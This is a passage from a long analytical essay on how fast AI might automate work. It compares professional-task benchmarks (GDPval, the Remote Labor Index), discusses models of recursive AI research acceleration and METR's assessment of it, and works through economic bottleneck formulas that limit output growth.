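The choice of tasks also raises the scores. The researchers kept only tasks that seemed suited to language models, put all the necessary information in the prompt, and left out work that involves opening files, using software or talking to people over several rounds. The 88–97% projected for 2030 is a success rate on self-contained writing tasks, not the share of all work that AI could do. Even at 97%, someone would still have to find the three unusable answers in every hundred.

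### GDPval

OpenAI's test uses fewer tasks and a tougher comparison. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn detailed written instructions and screenshots into a formatted guide to managing reservations.

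The main results cover 220 of these tasks, five from each occupation. Other professionals compared unlabelled work from the AI and a human expert, spending over an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect because the models had recognisable styles, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, compared with about 39% for GPT-5 and about 12% for the older GPT-4o. A later poster on *GDPval* by Patwardhan and colleagues reported roughly 74% for the top model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 2026 scores of 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

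The poster treats 50% as parity with experts, which is slightly generous because ties count in the AI's favour. If two equally good professionals tied in a fifth of comparisons, each would win or tie 60% of the time. Quality is also partly a matter of taste, since human graders agreed only 71% of the time. But 84.9% is well above any reasonable threshold for parity on this kind of work.

Even when an AI's finished file is as good as an expert's, the expert still has to spend time checking it. In the first round, a task took a person 404 minutes on average, and checking the AI's version took 109. If the expert tried GPT-5 once and redid the work whenever it fell short, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If 84.9% of the AI's work were accepted and checking took the same time, it would be about 2.3 times as fast. These estimates leave out the harm from serious mistakes.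 When graders re-examined GPT-5's losing entries, they rated about 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean time was 28.9 hours. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, 3D product models and data analysis. Reviewers ask whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

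When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Reviewers found amateurish quality in 46% of the failures and incomplete work in 36%. Some videos stopped early, some files were missing, and a house might change shape from one view to the next.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 2026 scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Some of the improvement came from a better set-up, which gave the newer models a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, a second agent to criticise the work, and a budget of $50 or $150 per project instead of $30.

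Scale Labs reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed, and two reviewers who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. But the low scores are probably right, because the failures are often obvious.

### Why GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one test and 6% on the other

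| | MIT study | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI produces | A short written answer | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | A complete freelance project |
| Median time for a person | 2.75 hours | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Passing standard | A manager would accept it unedited | As good as an expert's version, or better | A client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's |
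| First published result | 60%, all models pooled | 47.6%, best model | 2.5%, best model |
| Best score in 2026 | — | 84.9% | 15.8% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with a professional, so a lower human standard can't explain much of the gap between their results. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index was flat or rose slightly with the time a person needed, which is evidence against the idea that whole projects are harder simply because more can go wrong. If AI got each part of a project right 85% of the time, independently, a project with 17 parts would succeed only about 6% of the time, and longer projects would fail more often. On GDPval, by contrast, win rates did fall steadily as tasks got longer.

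The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval draws heavily on occupations that produce documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in design, video and 3D modelling, where an agent has to operate professional software and notice when something looks wrong. The flat relationship with length also makes it less likely that the MIT study's flat curve comes only from its short written format.

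The instructions also differ. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts GDPval's detailed task descriptions with the vaguer ones clients give freelancers. OpenAI's own experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5 did worse when researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, because it struggled to work out what the task required.

Scores can also depend on how closely reviewers inspect the work. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and untextured. A reviewer would have to open the model to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human reviewers with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that humans passed.

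Both tests cover much less than a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do all the work of a digital profession. Even the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client.

### The spread between occupations

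Scores vary far more between occupations on GDPval than between job families in the MIT study. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 81% of comparisons for counter and rental clerks, 17% for both industrial engineers and film and video editors, and 2% for audio and video technicians.

Much of that 79-point range could be luck, because each occupation has only five tasks in the 220-task set. If scores on single tasks varied with a standard deviation of 35 points, the average of five would have a standard error of about 16. Among 44 occupations, the highest and lowest averages would then typically be about 34 points above and below the mean, from roughly 13% to 82%, even if AI were equally good at all of them. The 2% for audio and video technicians is below even that range, probably because their work is sound and video.

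The MIT figures average over many tasks and 41 models, which removes most of the effect of luck. But they cover only tasks with written answers, which excludes the work on which AI is weakest, so the true spread across all computer-based work is probably wider than 19 points.

A field's average can also hide large differences within the field. Audio work was at the bottom of GDPval, yet Scale Labs lists sound effects and separating vocals among the earliest successes on the Remote Labor Index, along with logos, report writing and data retrieval. The 2026 models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Audio work is therefore too broad a category to have a single human-level threshold.

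The newest models show the same mixture of shared and uneven gains. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no GDPval score, but it compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several other tests of professional work. Astra scored higher on all of them. Scores rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1 on a test of reading printed music, and only from 47.4% to 50.0% on OpenAI's internal design tasks. OpenAI chose which tests to list, so the absence of any decline is weak evidence that the gains were general. The jump in reading music shows that a single skill can still improve suddenly while others improve little.

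### What repeated tests would show

To measure the compute window, researchers would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models, keep the human standard fixed, and plot success in each occupation against effective compute. The window would be narrow if most occupations reached the standard within one order of magnitude of compute, and wide if they reached it four or five orders apart or if some hardly improved.

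The existing results allow a rough first attempt. The logistic curve works in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. If every field gains log-odds at the same rate, then

window = (log-odds of the best field − log-odds of the worst) ÷ gain per order of magnitude

In the MIT study, the gap between legal work and repair is about 0.81, and models gained about 0.36 a year. If effective compute grew by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, models gained 0.30 per order of magnitude. The two fields would then reach the same success rate about 2.7 orders of magnitude apart, or a little over two years. At the same rate, any one field would take about 12 years to go from 10% success to 90%, so the fields would improve slowly and almost together.

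Scores on the other two tests have risen much faster. The best GDPval score rose by 1.8 in log-odds within a year, and the best Remote Labor Index score rose by 2.0 in under eight months, although that test's set-up also improved. The MIT study includes no model released after August 2025, so it can't show whether progress on written work sped up too. If it did, and the gap between job families stayed the same, they would reach the same level within months of one another.

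An average of 84.9% on GDPval already implies some clustering of scores across occupations. Each of the 44 occupations contributes the same number of tasks, so at least 30 must have scores above 55%. A year earlier, the best model's average was below 50%. Publishing each occupation's score for every new model would show whether the lowest-scoring occupations are catching up.

However, GPT-5.5's scores on the two tests still differ by a large margin, 4.4 in log-odds. Even if scores on the Remote Labor Index kept rising at their recent rate of about 3 in log-odds a year, it would take around another year and a half for a comparable model to do as well on freelance projects as GPT-5.5 did on GDPval. That corresponds to nearly two orders of magnitude of effective compute, and more if the better set-up accounts for much of the recent gain. Work that neither test includes, such as handling a client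 over several months, could extend the window further.

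## What happens when AI research is among the automated tasks

Effective compute has recently grown by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, but it may grow faster if AI takes over the work of AI researchers and speeds up algorithmic progress. AI would then reach human level on the remaining tasks sooner.

### Round the loop

Suppose a company trains a model that can write and debug the code for its experiments. One turn of the loop goes like this:

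1. Researchers hand over the coding, so the team tests more ideas each month.
2. Some of those ideas make training more efficient, so the same chips supply more effective compute.
3. The company trains its next model with the extra effective compute, and that model passes the thresholds of more tasks.
4. Some of those tasks belong to AI research, so the new model takes over more of it.

AI can help with research without making each turn faster than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the condition for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress speeds up even if the company adds no people or chips:

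a + b · c > 1

Each letter is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Here *a* is the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on how much further improvement researchers make in a year, *b* is the effect of AI's capabilities on that yearly improvement, and *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities.

In traditional industries, a is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. If a is 0.5 and b · c is 0.3, then a + b · c is 0.8, and the growth rate of efficiency has fallen by 37% by the time efficiency has risen tenfold. If b · c is 0.7 instead, the sum is 1.2, and the growth rate has risen by 58% at the same point.

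### Where the loop can stall

The most familiar obstacle is work that still needs people. If coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI may also lack taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running.

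Chips are another limit. If AI proposes a thousand ideas a week and the company has enough chips to test only fifty, the rest have to wait. Running the AI researchers also takes chips, as does the next training run. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but some improvements work in small runs and fail in large ones, so the company still has to run large tests. A training run that lasts months also delays the next round of improvement, however fast the AI researchers work.

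Whether progress speeds up also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Tom Davidson estimates that each doubling of the total effort ever spent on AI software research has brought about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research and the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers whenever efficiency doubles. Each doubling of cumulative effort would then take about 16% less time than the one before. If the figure were 0.8 instead of 1.25, each would take about 15% longer. Davidson calls the spending data behind his estimate shaky, so the true figure could be above or below 1.

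### Davidson's simulation

Davidson designed the *Full Takeoff Model* for Open Philanthropy to combine these effects. At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI can then do. It adds AI's work to research on algorithms and chips and to the world economy, which pays for larger training runs.

Davidson's best guess is that AI will take about 5 years to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to readily automating all of them. Without AI's contribution to its own progress, it would take about 12. Both estimates assume that this requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute (the "effective FLOP gap"), so effective compute grows by an average of 0.8 orders of magnitude a year with AI's contribution and 0.33 without it.

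Automation raises research output in two ways. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1 ÷ (1 − x). Companies can also run many more AI workers than they ever had people on the automated tasks. On Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining tasks hold research back, this raises the multiplier to at most 1 ÷ (1 − x)³:

| Share of research tasks automated | Research output multiplied by |
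|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 to 2 |
| 50% | 2 to 8 |
| 75% | 4 to 64 |

The higher figures assume unlimited AI workers and are short-term gains, since faster research runs into diminishing returns sooner. The full simulation lowers them further by reserving some of the work for equipment or, in software research, for the chips that run experiments.

Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. Among those that reached full automation by 2100, the median time was 2.9 years. A tenth took less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5. The median is below his best guess of 5 years because the typical gap was narrower and because, in some runs, AI research was easier to automate than other work.

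Most of the takeoffs under a year happen in one of two circumstances. In one, the gap is narrow and the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips. A developer that went from 1% of the chips to 10% would cross a gap of one order of magnitude without better algorithms. In the other, AI takes over much of AI research before it can do 20% of other work. Both kinds of takeoff are continuous, because the simulation contains no sudden jumps in ability. Davidson adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year, mostly to allow for such a jump.

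The results depend most on how much compute full automation requires. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. Effective compute has already been growing faster than the average in his five-year scenario, largely because companies have spent so much on chips. His calendar dates therefore look less useful than his estimate that feedback makes the crossing about 2.5 times faster.

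### Research first, or everything together

The effect of the feedback loop also depends on whether AI can do research tasks earlier or later than other work. Suppose the largest training run is at 10^28 effective FLOP and automating the last task requires 10^32. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until AI can do most AI research, and by 1.5 a year after that.

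If research comes first, AI can do most of it at 10^29, and the thresholds for other work lie between 10^30 and 10^32. If everything comes together, all the thresholds lie between 10^31.5 and 10^32, and AI can do most research halfway through that range:

| | Research first | Everything together |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most AI research | Year 2 | Year 7.5 |
| Other work begins to cross | Year 2.7 | Year 7 |
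| The last task crosses | Year 4 | Year 7.7 |

With research first, the other tasks cross in 16 months instead of the four years they would have taken at the original rate. With everything together, the loop starts five and a half years later, because AI helped little with the first 3.5 orders of magnitude. But very few tasks still lag by then, and the last one crosses about two months after the loop starts. Davidson's model has the same trade-off. If the compute required for full automation is fixed, a narrower gap makes takeoff faster but later.

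If AI research were automated first, people inside AI companies would get two years' warning, but someone watching law firms and hospitals would see no sign of automation for the first eight months of that time. If all tasks were automated together, everyone would get eight months' warning, after seven years with little sign of automation.

Davidson's simulations show a similar difference, with a median time from 20% to 100% automation of 4.3 years for AI research tasks and 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy. Most of the acceleration comes late. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time for algorithmic efficiency is 2.4 years. It falls to 1.2 years with two years to go, and to about ten weeks with one year to go.

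All this assumes that faster research brings every other threshold closer. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities, in which AI gets better at AI research benchmarks but not at most economically valuable work. In that case, research could speed up while AI hardly improved at nursing or negotiation, and the tasks would be automated further apart in time.

### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

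Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on automation, but it produces them itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records and had Claude rate its own contribution to them.

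The index can rise faster than Claude's abilities because it counts the work above a fixed threshold. So much work is already at the level just below that a modest improvement could move a large share of it above the threshold within months. Even if supervision took no time, automating 26% of research would multiply output by only 1.35 to 2.5 under Davidson's formulas.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. This is also a self-reported milestone. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

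The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

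METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated at least 1.5 times, which did not establish a twofold acceleration, and the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

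Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gives little weight to staff claims that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because staff answered informal polls with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed the questions.

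There are good reasons for caution about the twofold figure. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one step up at Claude Mythos, and the steady rise in Epoch AI's own index fits that view. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details could help others go faster.

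A doubled pace on the index probably doesn't mean that effective compute is growing twice as fast. For its growth to double from the usual estimate of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year to 2.4, algorithms would have to improve about 45-fold a year instead of threefold, assuming physical compute still grew fivefold. It seems more likely that part of the gain comes from post-training on the kinds of task the index measures, which would help less with the tasks that lag.

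A doubled pace would not necessarily sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would do so only if each additional point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, roughly a year's progress, productivity would grow by a factor of 3.6 instead of the required 8.1. The true gain may be lower if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, but Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

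A company could pass that point without noticing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's reactor example. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. If it were 1.1 and each cycle took six months, those effects would take more than three and a half years to double. Progress can also be rapid for other reasons while the number is below 1, so METR's finding doesn't show whether Anthropic has passed the threshold.

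METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its assessment several times as it received more data and isn't confident in the result. Outsiders know even less. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that the public evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If research tasks do cross first, the public will get the longer warning only if the companies disclose it.

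## Lagging tasks and the growth of output

Even if AI takes over most cognitive tasks within a few years, total output may grow slowly at first, because the tasks AI can't yet do limit how much the automated ones can add. Tasks that limit output in this way are called *bottleneck tasks*.

A hypothetical firm employs 100 people to inspect houses and write a report on each one. Each report takes two hours on site and two hours at a desk, so the firm completes 200 in an eight-hour day. If AI writes the reports, everyone spends the whole day on site and output doubles to 400. Making the AI ten times faster adds nothing, because every report still needs a visit. If AI also learns to assess photographs of roofs and pipes, cutting each visit to one hour, output doubles again to 800. Automating the first half of the original job therefore adds 200 reports a day, while automating the next quarter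 adds 400.

The firm can substitute one kind of work for another to some extent. With writing almost free, it could include a repair plan with cost estimates in every report. Customers might pay more for these reports even though the number of visits stayed the same.

### The bottleneck formula

Economists often describe this with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function. For N equally important tasks, it is

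Y = [(y₁^ρ + y₂^ρ + … + y_N^ρ) ÷ N]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output and each y is the amount of one task that people or machines do. Here ρ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, unlike earlier, where it was a correlation. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If the relative price of two kinds of work changes by 1%, the relative amounts that firms use change by about σ%. When σ is 0, only the scarcest task matters, as with the house visits. When σ is 1, unlimited work on half of the tasks allows unlimited output. Davidson's best guess is that ρ is −0.5, which makes σ two-thirds.

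Suppose people do one unit of every task, so that total output Y is 1, and AI then takes over a share x of the tasks. People move to the remaining tasks and can do 1 ÷ (1 − x) units of each. If AI does the same amount of each automated task, total output also rises to 1 ÷ (1 − x), which is the minimum gain.

For the maximum, let the amount of AI work grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, y^ρ shrinks to zero for every automated task, and only the human tasks remain in the formula:

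Y = [(1 − x) · (1 ÷ (1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1 ÷ (1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent is 3, which gives the upper limit quoted earlier for automated research.

| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by at least | Output multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Most of the gain comes with the last tasks. In the middle column, output rises by 99 units by the time AI has automated 99% of the tasks, and 90 of those units come after it has automated 90%.

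A large but finite AI workforce can raise output most of the way to its maximum. If AI has automated half of the tasks and does ten times as much of each as people do of theirs, output is 4.6 times its original level. If AI does a hundred times as much, output is 6.6 times the original, and the limit is 8. But Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy describes the evidence behind his choice of ρ as only weakly relevant. No economy has had a thousand times more of one kind of work and no more of another, so the largest numbers in the table follow from the formula and are not forecasts.

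### Applying the output test

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Suppose the share of tasks that are automated rises linearly from 0 to 100% over T years, firms use AI as soon as it is ready, and nothing else makes the economy grow. With s years left until full automation, people do s/T of the tasks.

With the minimum gain, output is T ÷ s when s years are left. It first doubles within a year when s ÷ (s − 1) = 2, so the one-year doubling starts with two years left, when output is T ÷ 2. Four years earlier, automation had not begun and output was 1, so the takeoff is slow if T ÷ 2 is at least 2, or T is at least 4 years.

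With the maximum gain, output is (T ÷ s)³, where s is the number of years left. The first one-year doubling starts when s ÷ (s − 1) equals the cube root of 2, about 1.26, so s is about 4.85. For output to have doubled by then, T ÷ 4.85 must be at least 1.26, so T must be at least about 6.1 years.

These thresholds are a simple calculation from the two formulas, not results from Davidson or Christiano. They show that tight bottlenecks make it easier for a takeoff to count as slow. A five-year rise would be slow with the minimum gain and fast with the maximum. Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% to 100% automation takes five years. If automation rises in a straight line, the whole rise takes 6.25 years, which is just long enough to count as slow in both cases. The median of his simulations is 2.9 years, which corresponds to about 3.6 years for the whole rise and is fast in both cases.

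As x approaches 100%, both formulas give infinite output, which is impossible. Even for the minimum gain, AI at 99% automation would have to do a hundred times as much of each task as people once did, and the economy would run short of chips, machines, energy or materials first. The thresholds don't depend on what happens near 100%. The first one-year doubling happens between 50% and 75% automation with the minimum gain when T is 4 years, and between about 21% and 37% with the maximum gain when T is 6.1 years.

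In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects a couple of doublings of output to take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and each later doubling to take slightly more than half as long as the last. But he gives more than a 20% chance that a doubling will take less than an eighth as long as the one before.

### When the last tasks take longest

The straight line matters because it means AI masters the hardest tasks as quickly as the easiest. With the minimum gain, output doubles each time the human share of tasks halves. On a straight line, each halving takes half as long as the one before, so growth accelerates. But if people still do half of the tasks in year 2, a quarter in year 4 and an eighth in year 8, each doubling of output takes twice as long as the last, and growth slows even though AI keeps automating more tasks.

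In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) derive a slow tail of this kind. In their model, firms use data both to improve the tasks they have already automated and to automate new ones. Even if the economy eventually automates everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law, as in the example. Growth is still explosive in their model when firms can also accumulate capital, so a slow tail doesn't guarantee slow growth.

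In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh consider whether the complexity of human work has a limit. If it does, AI can reach that limit and automate everything. If there are always enough more complex tasks, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever. The first case allows the late surge in the table, while the second can delay it indefinitely. Nobody has measured the distribution of task complexity well enough to tell which case is right.

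### Cost disease and weak links

*Baumol's cost disease*, named after the economist William Baumol, is the tendency for spending to move towards work whose productivity grows slowly. In the CES example with half of the tasks automated, the automated half receives half of all spending if AI does as much of each task as people do of theirs. That share falls to 9% if AI does 100 times as much, and to 1% if it does 10,000 times as much, so the work at which AI has become extremely productive ends up as a very small part of the economy.

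Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. They found that bottlenecks can restrain growth for as long as essential tasks remain unautomated, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Their model therefore allows a long period of gradual growth followed by a surge.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the remaining tasks "weak links". They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, their productivity would have barely grown by 2023, even with machines improving at their historical rate. Better machines help only with the tasks that machines do, so growth came from automating more tasks.

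To see what AI could add, Jones and Tonetti imagine machines that perform some set of tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

They set σ at one-half. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2%. They estimate that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, and infinite productivity at all of it would raise output by 50%. That gain would fall to 14% if σ were one-quarter and rise to 238% if it were three-quarters.

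Output could therefore fail to double even if AI took over all cognitive work overnight. But this calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle, whereas Davidson's formula moves them to the remaining tasks. With σ at two-thirds, Jones and Tonetti's exponent would be 2, and moving the workers raises it to 3. Automating half of the economy would then multiply output by four if the workers stay idle and by eight if they move. The actual gain is probably in between, since an unemployed accountant can't immediately become an electrician.

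Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up invention. In their January draft, growth accelerates, but output per person is only 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above by 2060. They tried three assumptions about the last tasks, and the results were almost the same for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth falls in the long run to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves become more productive.

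Jones and Tonetti's draft is very preliminary, and its estimates of how much work machines have taken over come from asking ChatGPT. In January, they put the gap between machine and worker productivity growth at 5 percentage points a year or more, but their March draft lowered that minimum to 3 points. They also calibrate future automation to a period when the automated share of tasks rose from 33% to 81% over 73 years. Their simulation is therefore weak evidence against a fast capability takeoff. It is better evidence that, if capabilities rise quickly, output may rise much less.

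*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and argues for at least 30% because automation will come sooner. Output doubles in 5.7 years at 13% growth, which is too slow for Christiano's four-year doubling, and in 2.6 years at 30%.

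Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains to arrive only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. But he warns that some dangers may come sooner, because breaking a single link can ruin a whole process. A criminal could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Work that growth can do without

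A task that AI fails to master doesn't necessarily hold the economy back. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for growth to continue, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production, logistics and scientific research are probably bottlenecks. Live music, hospitality and the writings of academic economists may be supplementary. If the last tasks to reach human level are supplementary, output can take off well before AI automates everything.

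Restrepo shows that once AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing, the economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power. The world's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29% a year. At that rate, output would double every 2.7 years. If AI also automates science, growth is faster, but it still doesn't become infinite unless computing power does.

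How smoothly the economy automates depends on whether chips or methods for automating tasks are scarce. If AI can already do a task but chips are scarce, firms automate gradually, starting with the work that needs the least computing power. If chips are plentiful but developers are still looking for methods, firms automate each task as soon as someone finds a way. Employment in that task then drops at once, and wages can jump up or down. Restrepo accepts that the real path may alternate between the two.

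### Processes that need every step

Some work loses most of its value if any part of it is poor. Economists call models of such work *O-ring* models, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) multiply the quality of all the tasks in a process and give each worker a fixed amount of time to divide among them. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains the idea with a manager who needs to spend less time on scheduling.

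Suppose the manager divides her day equally between scheduling and training staff, and the quality of each task equals the fraction of the day she spends on it. The value of her work is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If an AI can schedule with a quality of 0.4, she can train staff all day, and the value becomes 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. The AI schedules less well than she did, but using it still raises output by 60%.

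She would start using the AI when its quality passed 0.25, and would hand over half of her job at once. Output would hardly change, because at that point working with the AI is worth almost the same as working without it. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that firms may need to automate several tasks together even when AI improves smoothly. The number of automated tasks can therefore rise suddenly without a sudden rise in output.

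Output itself can rise abruptly when AI completes the last step in a process. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that the gains from automation depend on whether the steps AI can do are next to each other. For example, suppose an insurance claim has five steps of 20 minutes each, and a clerk needs 15 minutes to instruct and check the AI for each unbroken run of steps:

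| Steps AI does | Clerk's time per claim |
|---|---|
| None | 100 minutes |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 85 minutes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 55 minutes |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 50 minutes |
| All five | 15 minutes |

Automating four of the steps, but not the third, doubles the number of claims a clerk can handle. Automating the third step as well then more than triples that number, although the step took only 20 minutes. Demirer and colleagues also report that, in existing workflows, AI is more likely to do a step if it does the neighbouring ones.

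This is the strongest economic reason to expect a late jump, but it applies to one process at a time. If one firm is waiting for AI that can read damaged documents and another for AI that can negotiate, their output will jump in different years. Total output would surge only if many processes were held back by the same missing skill, such as dealing with exceptions or noticing mistakes.

### What software projects show

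Programming is an early test, because AI has automated much of it while other parts of software development still depend on people. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

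A bottleneck could easily produce those numbers. If coding takes up 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, releases rise by 30%. The rest of the work is deciding what to build, reviewing changes, testing them and dealing with users. Code review can also become the constraint, as it did at Anthropic. If developers submit 280 changes a week instead of 100 but their colleagues can review only 110, the team completes only 10% more changes.

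Other explanations are possible. Developers may split their work into smaller pieces when AI writes it, so that coding activity rises faster than the amount of useful code. A release can also contain many more features than the previous one, which a count of releases would miss. Downloads depend on how much software people want, and people don't need more calendar apps just because developers make more of them.

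The study is good evidence that a large gain on one task can lead to only a small gain in finished products. It doesn't show what will happen when AI can also review, test and plan, and the bottleneck formula predicts that automating those tasks will add the most. Both sides of the takeoff dispute can therefore accept the result. Software is also a small part of the economy, and its tasks are unusually easy for AI to learn and check. Hospitals and building firms may have tighter bottlenecks, or they may gain more from automating the paperwork that takes up their staff's time.

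### Limits that remain after AI can do all cognitive work

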